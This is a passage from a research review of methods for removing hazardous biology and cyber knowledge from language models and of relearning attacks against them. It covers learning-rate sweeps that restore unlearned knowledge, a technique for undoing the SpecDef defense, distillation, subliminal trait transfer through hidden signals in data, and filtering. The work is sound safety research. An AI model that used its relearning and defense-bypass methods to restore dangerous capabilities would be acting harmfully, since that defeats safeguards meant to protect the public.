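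BECON's advantage faded with larger fine-tuning budgets. Nguyen and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on harmful instructions and measured how often its responses were harmful. After five passes, the rate was 1.0% with BECON and 42.6% with TAR. BECON's rate rose to 27.5% after 20 passes and 52.5% after 100, close to TAR's 54.9%. Raising the learning rate also made harmful responses more common with BECON, from 1.0% at a learning rate of 0.00001 to 34.3% at 0.00005 and 54.8% at 0.0005. They conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

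### A sweep of learning rates

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tested older defenses much more severely. They fine-tuned published unlearned versions of the eight-billion-weight Llama 3 on 1,020 WMDP biology questions and tested them on 255 others. Each run lasted up to 510 steps of six questions, which is three passes through the training questions. It stopped early if accuracy exceeded 60% or if the model's perplexity on ordinary text doubled. The table shows the average number of steps needed to pass 60% at four of the five learning rates, or the final accuracy where the models fell short.

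| Model | Starting accuracy | 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 25.9% | Reached 55.8% | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| NPO | 28.2% | Reached 50.6% | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO + SAM | 27.5% | Reached 45.6% | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| TAR | 29.0% | Reached 30.7% | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Untreated Llama | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

None of the unlearning methods tested stopped relearning once Rosati and colleagues had tried enough learning rates. TAR looked almost perfect at the lowest learning rate, but at a rate five times higher, its model exceeded 60% in less than one pass through the questions. Adding SAM to NPO helped little. The tests left out CIR because its developers had not released a model, and they did not cover MCU and BECON, which came later.

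This result doesn't prove that the knowledge had survived. The untreated model also had to gain 12 points to pass 60%, so it must have learned new facts or test-taking habits from the questions. Even a model pretrained on data filtered to remove hazardous text passed 60% after about 126 steps at the highest learning rate. The unlearned models got there faster, so they may have retained some knowledge, but the comparison is rough because the filtered model was a different model. The experiment does show that these methods can't keep biology knowledge from someone who has suitable text and tries several settings.

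### The theoretical limit

Rosati and colleagues also argue that slowing relearning can never give full security. Their starting point is a standard result about gradient-based training. In favorable conditions, the best method of this kind is guaranteed to bring the loss within ε of its minimum in about

√(2L · ‖θ_0 − θ*‖² / ε) steps

where θ_0 is the starting weights, θ* is the best weights for the new task, and L is a limit on how sharply the loss curves. A defender could try to trap training in a bad local minimum, increase the distance to θ*, or increase L. Rosati and colleagues reject the first option because such minima are rare, hard to find and possible to escape. They reject the second because a pretrained model already lies close to good weights for most tasks, and attempts to increase the distance have failed. That leaves L, and quadrupling L only doubles the guaranteed number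 of steps.

The paper that introduced the SpecDef defense proves that increasing a weight matrix's largest *singular value*, the most it can stretch an input, increases the curvature of the loss. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by a huge factor and adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's outputs, so the model behaves as before until someone trains it. With a factor of 10,000, every relearning run on an unlearned Llama broke the model before it relearned the biology. SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which is a large drawback for an open-weight model.

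Someone who understands the defense can undo it by spreading each large stretch over several layers. If a matrix stretches by a factor of M, k layers can each stretch by only the k-th root of M, so a factor of a million becomes three layers with a factor of 100 each. The model grows roughly in proportion to k. In an experiment on a small model with every layer protected, undoing a factor of 100,000 made the model about four times as large, and undoing 10 million made it about ten times as large. This growth would stop a casual user but not a well-funded group.

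Rosati and colleagues prove that only the weight matrices can increase curvature without limit, so the same response works against any defense of this type. The proof assumes that inputs are bounded and that the network's other components don't greatly amplify signals or their derivatives. It covers defenses that work by slowing training and doesn't prove that removing knowledge is impossible. A model that lacks the knowledge might relearn slowly because it has more to learn, which would correspond to a greater distance to θ* in the formula. Rosati and colleagues base their case against increasing that distance on earlier experiments, not a theorem.

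### How the budget decides the verdict

Chen and colleagues show how much the experimental settings can affect whether an unlearning method appears to resist relearning. They used Llama-3.2-1B and facts about invented authors, and fine-tuned each unlearned model and a reference model on the forget and retain sets together. The scores in the table range from 0 to 1 and measure how much of the forgotten text a model can complete correctly.

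| Passes and learning rate | Reference | RMU | NPO | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relearning | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 1 pass, 0.000005 | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| 1 pass, 0.00001 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 1 pass, 0.00002 | 0.103 | 0.611 | 0.259 | 0.178 |
| 5 passes, 0.00001 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| 10 passes, 0.00001 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

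At a learning rate of 0.000005, RMU seemed to have removed the facts, since its score stayed below the reference model's. Doubling the rate raised its score almost tenfold. After ten passes, the reference model had also learned much of the text, but all three unlearned models scored far higher. Plain gradient descent recovered almost nothing from any model, so a tester who used only that optimizer would have passed them all. Adam at a rate of 0.0001 damaged every model's general ability, which also made recovery look small.

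One response is to give every method the same small amount of fine-tuning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) fine-tunes on 50 forget-set documents for five passes at a learning rate of 0.00001. It argues that relearning should take little training, so that the result reflects how easily the knowledge returns, and it claims only to rank methods, not to measure absolute robustness. But the ranking can also change with the learning rate. In the table above, RMU is the most resistant of the three methods at 0.000005 and the least resistant at 0.00001.

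A test with 60 samples measures whether knowledge comes back with little effort, for example when a user fine-tunes briefly on related text. Training on a full corpus measures how much training it takes to teach the subject, so the result means little without a reference model for comparison. A learning-rate sweep tests whether the resistance holds when someone searches for the best settings, as anyone determined to restore the capability would. BECON's success with 60 samples is therefore compatible with the failures that Rosati and colleagues found. In their main relearning experiments on WMDP, Nguyen and colleagues varied the number of samples and passes but not the learning rate. Their sweep on harmful instructions suggests that a higher rate would weaken BECON on WMDP too.

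A fair comparison would start from the same original model and forget set and allow each method the same loss of general ability. Otherwise, a method can gain resistance by damaging the model, as pruning partly did on Qwen. Every model should get the same relearning text and number of examples, but the tester should tune the learning rate for each model and keep the run that recovers the most unlearned ability without ruining the model. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* also found that its measure of resistance depends on the step size.

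A relearning test should use held-out facts, and a reference model, or at least the untreated model, should get the same training. Counting only training steps can also understate how long relearning takes. When Rosati and colleagues undid the strongest version of SpecDef on their small model, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

Chen and colleagues come closest to this standard. They used a reference model and tried a range of learning rates, optimizers and training lengths. But their most detailed tests used a model with only about one billion weights and facts added by fine-tuning, and their pruned model started with much less general ability than the others. CIR and MCU have the best results on held-out facts from pretraining. The most useful next test of both would be to compare them with a reference model across a range of learning rates.

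## Distilling an unlearned model into a new one

Most unlearning methods keep the original weights, so enough fine-tuning may bring back any knowledge left in them. Distillation can avoid this by replacing the weights. A developer unlearns the dangerous knowledge from one model, then uses that model to teach a student that starts from random weights. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it should not pick up knowledge the teacher never expresses. No other form of compression has as strong a theoretical case for removing knowledge. In Lee and colleagues' experiment with English and Korean, only the student that started from random weights learned Korean about as slowly as its English-only teacher, which is consistent with this argument.

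The argument has a weak point, which is that a teacher's outputs contain much more than its best guess. The student matches the teacher's probability for every possible next token, v, by minimizing

Σ p_teacher(v) · log(p_teacher(v) / p_student(v))

The less likely tokens can reveal facts that the text does not mention. Lee and colleagues give an example in a post about their paper. Suppose a company has data centers in two cities, and a developer wants the student to learn only one location. If the teacher still retains both, it may give both cities a high probability at the end of a harmless sentence about the permitted one, and the student will learn both.

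### A student with random weights

Lee and colleagues tested the full procedure, which they call Unlearn-and-Distill, on two tasks. They trained their bilingual model to forget Korean but keep English, and a larger model, with 300 million weights, to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. For this unlearning step they used gradient difference, RMU or *MaxEnt*, which makes the model's probabilities on the forget set as even as possible. They then distilled each unlearned model into a student of the same design.

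MaxEnt produced good teachers. On arithmetic, it lowered accuracy from 86.8% to 1.3% on the operations it was meant to remove and from 87.5% to 79.5% on those it was meant to keep. On Korean text, it raised the prediction error from 3.47 to 12.38, about what a model would get by giving equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary.

The researchers distilled on the original pretraining text, including the Korean and the multiplication problems. On this material, the student learned to copy the teacher's uninformative responses, so nobody had to sort the text before distillation. In the language experiment, unlearning needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data.

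To test relearning, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the forget set for 500 steps at ten learning rates and reported the best score across rates at each point. For Korean, those steps cover about eight million tokens, far more than the five or ten examples that undid RMU on Zephyr-7B. The distilled students relearned more slowly than their unlearned teachers with all three methods, and some of their relearning curves came close to the reference model's. Their scores didn't necessarily stay low, since even the reference model reached about 50% on the forgotten arithmetic operations.

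The result depends on the teacher. RMU left the arithmetic teacher with 6.8% accuracy on the forgotten operations and only 62% on the retained ones, and the student distilled from it relearned faster than the others. In a separate trial on simple children's stories, Lee and colleagues made a small model unlearn telling stories involving trees. The student distilled from that model was vulnerable to relearning, which they would not have expected from a model trained on filtered data. This is the most direct evidence that a skill can pass from an unlearned teacher to a new student.

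### UNDO

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO (*Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs*):

1. They unlearn the capability, which produces the teacher.
2. They copy the teacher and damage all the copy's weights.
3. They distill the teacher into the damaged copy until it recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once.

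The damage follows the formula

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_teacher + α · β · N

where N is a set of random weights like those at the start of training, β sets the size of the noise, and α sets how much of the teacher to replace. With α = 0 the student is an exact copy of the teacher, and with α = 1 and β = 1 it starts from random weights. Suppose a weight is 0.50 and the random value is −0.20. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the new weight is 0.4 · 0.50 + 0.6 · 0.1 · (−0.20) = 0.188. Most of the damage at these settings comes from shrinking the weights rather than from the noise, and changing β made little difference in most of the tests.

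To compare levels of damage, the researchers measured *robustness* on a scale where 0 is the unlearned model's result after relearning and 1 is the reference model's. For example, if the unlearned model reaches 80% after relearning, the reference model 50% and the UNDO model 65%, the UNDO model's robustness is (65 − 80) / (50 − 80) = 0.5.

More damage (a higher α) made the model more robust but took longer to repair. For Korean, robustness rose roughly linearly with α, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For arithmetic, α had to be at least 0.55 to make a meaningful difference. At α = 0.6, the repair took about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic. In the discussion under their post, Lee and colleagues estimated that reaching a robustness of 0.5 takes about 30% of the compute needed for retraining. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the reference model's robustness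 with 60–80% of the training steps.

Those percentages probably understate the computation needed, because they cover only the student's training steps, and the teacher also has to process every piece of text. By a common rule of thumb, a training step takes about three times as much computation as running the model, so a teacher the same size as the student adds about a third to each step. If the steps are otherwise alike, 60–80% of the steps would take about 80–107% as much computation as retraining.

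UNDO damages all the weights in the same way, whether or not they matter for the forgotten skill. Chen and colleagues argue that how far the weights move doesn't by itself predict resistance to relearning, and that the changes should target the weights most important to the forget set. Aiming the damage at those weights might reduce the compute UNDO needs. Lee and colleagues consider this promising but did not test it.

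### The test on hazardous knowledge

The largest model that Lee and colleagues treated with UNDO was Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion weights. They used either MaxEnt or RMU to unlearn the biology and cybersecurity knowledge that WMDP tests, then applied UNDO with α = 0.25 and β = 0. With these settings, the second step added no noise and only multiplied every weight by 0.75. This keeps the weights in the same proportions, so it is a much weaker test of the argument than starting from random weights.

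UNDO slowed relearning for both subjects and both unlearning methods. The researchers tried several kinds of relearning text and a range of learning rates, and reported the most effective combination for each method. But UNDO lowered the model's MMLU score from 55% to 49%, and other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. The researchers had no version of Gemma pretrained without the hazardous text to compare it with, so the experiment can't show how close UNDO came to removal.

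Lee and colleagues think the main problem was too little distillation. They used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the two trillion in Gemma's pretraining, and they did not have the original data. This was not enough to repair heavier damage. With α = 0.35, the MMLU score recovered only to 37%, and with α = 0.6 it stayed at 25%, which is no better than guessing. No larger test of UNDO seems to have been published as of December 2026, so it is unclear whether more distillation would solve the problem.

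### Recovering facts from a teacher's probabilities

In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) measured how much a student model can learn about facts that its training examples leave out. They trained a GPT-2 teacher to memorize 6,000 random number sequences, each paired at random with one of 1,000 labels. They then trained students on some of the sequences, using the teacher's probabilities for all 1,000 labels. A student trained on 20% of the sequences gave the right label for 21% of the rest, and one trained on 80% did so for 65%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

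The pairs were random, so the students could not have inferred the missing labels from a general rule. The information must have come from the teacher's probabilities.

A simpler model shows how this can happen. Suppose the teacher multiplies each of d inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Each teacher output used to train the student gives one equation in the d unknown weights. With d independent equations, the student can solve for all the weights and reproduce everything the teacher memorized. In an experiment with d = 1,600, the teacher memorized about 2,000 random labels. A student trained on the teacher's outputs for 80% of them recovered at least 99% of the rest.

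These teachers had not unlearned anything. A student that perfectly copied an unlearned teacher would also copy its failure to answer, so the experiments show that probabilities can reveal facts the student has not seen, but not facts the teacher has suppressed. The leak depended on softening the teacher's probabilities to give unlikely labels more weight. Much less information leaked when the probabilities were concentrated on one label.

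### Traits passed on through unrelated text

A teacher model can also pass on traits through text unrelated to them, an effect called *subliminal learning*. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) had a model that favored owls write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers came to favor owls too.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. As *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) summarizes it, if a teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher. The basic idea fits in a few lines. Let Δ be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the shared starting point. On any text, the two models' outputs differ by about JΔ, where J records how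 much each output changes with each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by η · JᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The part of this movement that points toward the teacher is proportional to

(η · JᵀJΔ) · Δ = η · ‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative, whatever the text is about.

According to *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), the theory predicts that a student acquires the teacher's trait if it starts close enough to the teacher. A student with its own random weights doesn't meet this condition, but a lightly damaged UNDO student comes closer. The theorem is about weights rather than visible behavior, so distillation could also pull a lightly damaged student back toward knowledge that the teacher hides. This may be one reason UNDO was less robust with a low α.

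Skills can pass between models this way as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, then had it write word lists and answer ordinary instructions. They removed all digits and task-related words from this text and used it to train a student that started from the same base model. At each position, the student learned from the teacher's 32 most likely tokens. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's and 27% for a simple linear formula. When the student learned only from the text itself, its answers had the right format but explained none of the variation.

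But hiding the probabilities is not always enough. In another experiment, a student trained only on the text of a teacher's answers to unrelated instructions improved at counting letters, from 27.3% to 59.8%. The student could already partly do this task, so the training may have strengthened an existing skill rather than taught a new one.

### When traits pass between different models

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that subliminal learning doesn't require shared starting weights, so a random start may not prevent it. They taught small Pythia models to favor an animal, then trained other Pythia models, the students, on numbers that the first models wrote. The table shows how many students favored the animal more than every control student did, and the typical rise in the animal's probability among those students.

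| What differed between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 35.3 |
| Order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both | 19% | 0.8 |

Different starting weights therefore made the effect much weaker but did not eliminate it. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead, as in Lee and colleagues' method, preferences also passed between different models, and sharing a base model did not consistently increase the transfer. Much of this transfer came from the probabilities of the animal names. Between two Pythia models of different sizes, removing those names from the loss eliminated almost all of the transfer in one direction. An unlearned teacher might pass on less of the removed capability this way if unlearning has also lowered the probabilities of related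 words on harmless text.

Students that had barely begun pretraining acquired almost nothing from the teacher. When students were trained on the teacher's probabilities, the ability to acquire a preference appeared between steps 2,000 and 4,000 of a 143,000-step pretraining run. A student with random weights may therefore be hard to influence at first but become easier as distillation continues.

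Researchers disagree about how much subliminal learning depends on the training method, which matters here because distillation into a new model trains every weight. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, instead of small added matrices (LoRA), eliminated the effect, and that changing the system prompt usually weakened it. But Tang and colleagues found transfer in a small Pythia model when they trained all the weights.

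The choice of text matters too. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models when the prompts cover many subjects, as pretraining text does. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues report that rewording the prompts or mixing data from several teachers mostly suppresses the effect. Keeping only the teacher's most likely tokens is a less reliable defense. Behrens and Zdeborová found that removing the smallest probabilities reduced the leak of memorized labels, but Tang and colleagues found that using only the top 5 to 30 tokens strengthened the transfer of preferences.

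In most of these experiments, the teacher showed the trait when prompted, which an unlearned teacher is not supposed to do. The results therefore show that a hidden channel exists, but not how much suppressed knowledge would pass through it. A developer would still need to run a relearning test on the finished student.

### Who could use it

The method makes most sense for a company that already plans to distill a large model into a smaller one. Such a company has the pretraining data and would pay for distillation anyway, so the main extra costs are unlearning and testing. It would have to keep the teacher private, since the teacher's weights may still contain the dangerous knowledge.

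A company with no such plan would save little or nothing compared with retraining on filtered data. Unlearning needs few labels, but a critic commenting on Lee and colleagues' post argued that filtering may not need many either, because a developer could label a small sample and train a classifier to sort the rest. Lee and colleagues replied that developers can use unlearning to respond to harmful behavior they see in a finished model, whereas they can't know the effects of filtering until pretraining ends. The critic had also hoped for near-perfect robustness at 1% of pretraining compute and found UNDO's results underwhelming, but accepted that a run at 10% could be a useful trial before a full distillation.

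People who download an open-weight model usually have neither its pretraining data nor enough computing power to repair heavy damage. Judging by the Gemma experiment, they could expect a model that is somewhat more resistant to relearning but noticeably weaker.

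## Filtering training data and building parts that can be deleted

A developer who has not yet started pretraining can leave the hazardous text out of the training data, so that nothing has to be removed later. UNDO is meant to produce a similar model after pretraining. Most unlearning experiments lack a reference model that never saw the hazardous text, and a model trained on filtered text comes close to being one. A relearning test on such a model therefore measures how much training it takes to teach the subject to a model that has seen very little of it, rather than detecting leftover knowledge.

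### Filtering out hazardous biology

O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter to remove weapons-related biology from training data. In the first stage, a program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. About 92% of documents contain too few of these terms to be flagged and go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier reads the rest and estimates how likely each one is to be hazardous. This allows the filter to keep harmless documents that mention pathogens, such as a leaflet advising people to cover their coughs. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

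The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They did not filter the data for one model. For the "strong filter" model, they removed every document the blocklist had flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in a final phase on higher-quality text. For the "weak filter" model, they used the classifier in the final phase only, which lowered the share removed there to 4.96%.

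Both filtered models scored at about chance on the WMDP biology questions when the answer options were hidden, and they showed no clear loss of general ability. With the options visible, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but slightly higher than models treated with circuit breaking.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the forget set for two passes, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the models with safeguards added after pretraining. The test was demanding because the WMDP questions were based on the papers in the forget set. But the filter's blocklist also came from those papers, so the filter may suit WMDP better than hazardous biology in general.

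Fine-tuning on harmless text gave an even clearer result, as training on Wikipedia articles left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking. Ten passages of general biology had been enough to undo most of RMU's effect on Zephyr-7B. Together, the two tests come closest to showing that knowledge is absent from a language model of this size, because the filtered models revealed no hidden knowledge after training on harmless text and learned the subject only slowly from hazardous text.

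### The cost of teaching a filtered model

The 305 million tokens equal about 0.06% of the number used in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues say this is not a large amount in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands. They expect the text to be harder to get than the computing power, since collecting good material could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that the computing would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text.

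The 10,000-step figure also depends on the type of training text. The filtered model that Rosati and colleagues trained on WMDP questions instead of papers passed 60% after only about 126 steps.

Maiwald and colleagues experimented on models that predict missing parts of protein sequences, with between 8 million and 3 billion weights. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predictions about those proteins and barely affected predictions about others. Training on the withheld data then restored almost all of the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this cost less than $80 and took roughly 0.4% of the computation used in pretraining. Models that really lacked the capability could therefore still be taught it cheaply. The researchers point out that most of the relevant protein data is public, which may not be true of other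 hazardous material. They measured only how well the models predict, not whether anyone could use them to cause harm.

Two studies used medical knowledge as a safer test subject and found that filtered language models can also relearn quickly. In one of them, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights and measured how many tokens of medical papers each needed to match an unfiltered model at predicting such papers. At the largest size, a model trained on data with whole medical documents removed needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as an RMU model. A model trained on data with individual medical words and phrases removed needed 13 times as many as the RMU model.

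In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also tested whether suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining improves on filtering. They removed the documents most related to medicine, which made up 20% of the training text. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size. They applied RMU to a model already trained on filtered documents.

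| Weights (millions) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering + RMU | Document filtering + suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

With document filtering alone, the largest model caught up after 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. O'Brien and colleagues used 3,000 times as much text. The difference is probably mostly because a model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and layout, whereas answering the WMDP questions requires particular facts. Medicine also overlaps with the general biology that stayed in the training data.

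The largest model took about 20 times as long to catch up with suppression as with filtering alone, and it lost little general ability. If a model learns a subject more slowly than one that never saw it, something in its weights must be interfering with learning, in addition to any missing knowledge. Longer training has tended to overcome this kind of interference. Glarou and Jaggi chose the most effective learning rate for relearning in each model, but by the end of a longer run, their suppressed models were no worse at medical questions than models trained with token filtering.

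### Information supplied in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still answer questions about hazardous biology when the prompt included the relevant abstract, because filtering removes facts but not the ability to read. A model with a search tool could find such a passage itself, so filtering protects least where the information is easy to look up. However, the test was easy because the researchers designed the questions so that a non-expert could answer them from the abstract. Carrying out a long project from scattered papers would demand much more.

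Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, and the combination gave the best overall protection across the tests. But every defense failed when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts.

Refusal training could add another safeguard if a model can recognize a subject it knows little about. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer others. The token-filtered model, which was trained with medical words removed, declined new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without becoming noticeably more likely to refuse other requests. The document-filtered model refused other requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that, to recognize a medical question, a token-filtered model only has to distinguish words it has trained on from words it has not.

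### Errors in the labels

A filter works only as well as the labels that decide what it removes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites 98% recall and 44% precision for the hazardous-biology classifier in O'Brien and colleagues' work. In a collection with 1,000 hazardous documents, such a classifier would catch 980, miss 20 and also remove about 1,250 harmless documents. Raising the threshold for removal would spare more harmless documents but miss more hazardous ones.

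Hazardous passages can also appear in otherwise harmless documents. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases quoted in English web pages. Their filter therefore labels each token. One version lets the model read medical tokens but does not train it to predict them, while the other replaces them with a placeholder. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens preserved more of the model's knowledge of biology than filtering documents.

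The advantage grew with model size. Rathi and Radford measured it by calculating how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. For their largest model, this was about 1/30 of the filtered model's computation with document filtering and less than 1/7,000 with the placeholder method. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored about as well as they would have by guessing.

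To see how much label errors matter, researchers flipped some of the labels at random and trained new models. The first few errors did the most harm. A developer can partly make up for a poor classifier by removing everything that looks even slightly suspicious. This discards a lot of harmless text, but a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what is left. In the experiments, aggressive filtering made the models somewhat worse at everything.

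Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in larger models, since a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. This risk is the main reason to look beyond filtering. If filters will always miss some hazardous text, a developer can try to control which weights learn from it.

### Reserving neurons and attention heads

*Gradient routing* is a family of training methods that control which weights each piece of text can change. Shilov and colleagues developed a version called *selective gradient masking* (SGTM). Before training, they reserve a few neurons and attention heads in every layer for the unwanted subject. After training, they prune the model by setting the reserved weights to zero.

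Two masking rules keep the subject in the reserved part:

- For text with a label for the unwanted subject, the whole network makes its prediction, but only the reserved weights change.
- For text that is confidently labeled as something else, the reserved weights count as zero while the network makes its prediction, so the other weights learn to manage without them.

All remaining text has no label, and the network trains on it in the ordinary way, with every weight active and free to change.

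In the main experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons for it. They labeled articles using Wikipedia's own topic classifier, then treated a random tenth of the non-biology articles as confidently labeled and the rest as unlabeled.

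For comparison, they trained one model with a weak filter that removed only biology articles, and another with a strict filter that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They also applied RMU to an unfiltered model. They then fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology articles as well as the unfiltered model had.

| Model | Steps to regain biology | Biology tokens (millions) |
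|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 |

About 137 million of the training set's 3.7 billion tokens, or 3.7%, were biology text. The SGTM model therefore needed about two thirds as much biology text as the training set contained, while the RMU model needed about a tenth. Compared with the filtered models, SGTM comes close to removal, but RMU does not.

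SGTM made training slightly less efficient. On general subjects, the finished model did as well as an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computation, although Shilov and colleagues also give the figure as 6%. For medicine, chemistry and the environment, the figure was 38%, compared with 7% for the weak filter and 67% for the strict one.

A model that is worse in general might also relearn more slowly, which would make SGTM look better than it is. To check this, Shilov and colleagues compared the finished SGTM model with earlier versions of the filtered models that were only as good on general subjects. In this comparison, SGTM took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model, and its advantage over the strictly filtered model disappeared after about 100 steps. Its biology loss also fell faster at first than the weakly filtered model's. The researchers conclude that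 SGTM may have removed some of the knowledge "in a more superficial manner", though most of it was still slow to return.

### Leakage

When hazardous text has no label, SGTM lets it change every weight, including those that will stay in the model. *Leakage* measures how much of the text's content ends up there. Shilov and colleagues define it as

leakage = (labeled-out tokens an ordinary model would need to learn as much) / (unlabeled tokens the SGTM model saw)

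where both counts refer to text on the unwanted subject. They measured it with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted subject. First, they trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish and recorded how well each one predicted Spanish. Next, they trained an SGTM model in which a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label. After they deleted its reserved weights, this model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7%.

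With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because a model learns from unlabeled text as it would from any other text. In the largest SGTM model in this experiment, with 64 million weights, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when up to 40% of the Spanish text had no label, though smaller models leaked more.

The probable reason is *absorption*. Once labeled Spanish text has trained the reserved weights to handle Spanish, those weights respond most strongly to any Spanish text, so they also take most of the updates from unlabeled Spanish text. In support of this, Shilov and colleagues switched off all masking in a trained model and found that Spanish text produced much larger relative updates in the reserved weights than in the others.

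The 0.7% figure may be too low, however. Deleting part of a network can make its predictions artificially bad by pushing the probabilities of relevant words close to zero. Shilov and colleagues adjusted the outputs to correct for this in their other tests, but not when they measured leakage. Spanish is also unusually easy to separate from English, since the two languages share few words. Hazardous biology shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary biology, so more of it might leak.

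### A separate module for each subject

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM (*gradient-routed auxiliary modules*), gives each layer a large core of feed-forward neurons and adds a small module for each sensitive subject. The layer's output for an input h is

output = core(h) + m_1 · module_1(h) + m_2 · module_2(h) + …

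where each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. One training run can then produce many models. A company could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for the public. With four modules there are 16 combinations, and filtering would need a separate training run for each.

When GRAM trains on virology text, the core and the virology module make predictions together. The module always learns from this text, but the core learns from it only some of the time. On general text, the core always learns, and training sometimes switches on a random module so that the core learns to work both with and without modules.

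Roland and colleagues tested the method on four subjects that made up about 1% of the training data: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialized code. They also included general scientific papers in the core's training data, so that a module could not look useful merely because it had learned how papers are laid out.

They report results as a *compute ratio*, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to become as good at a subject as the model under test. A ratio of 1 means the model under test is as good as the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.6 means it is only as good as the ordinary model was 60% of the way through training. The table shows the ratios for small models trained on children's stories, where the "subjects" were story topics such as alien encounters. The last column shows the ratios after the researchers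 fine-tuned each model on 128 passages from each removed topic.

| Method | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapters added later | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM matched filtering almost exactly, while fine-tuning nearly reversed the unlearning. Even filtering left a ratio of 0.78, because a model learns most of what it needs to write about aliens from stories about other topics.

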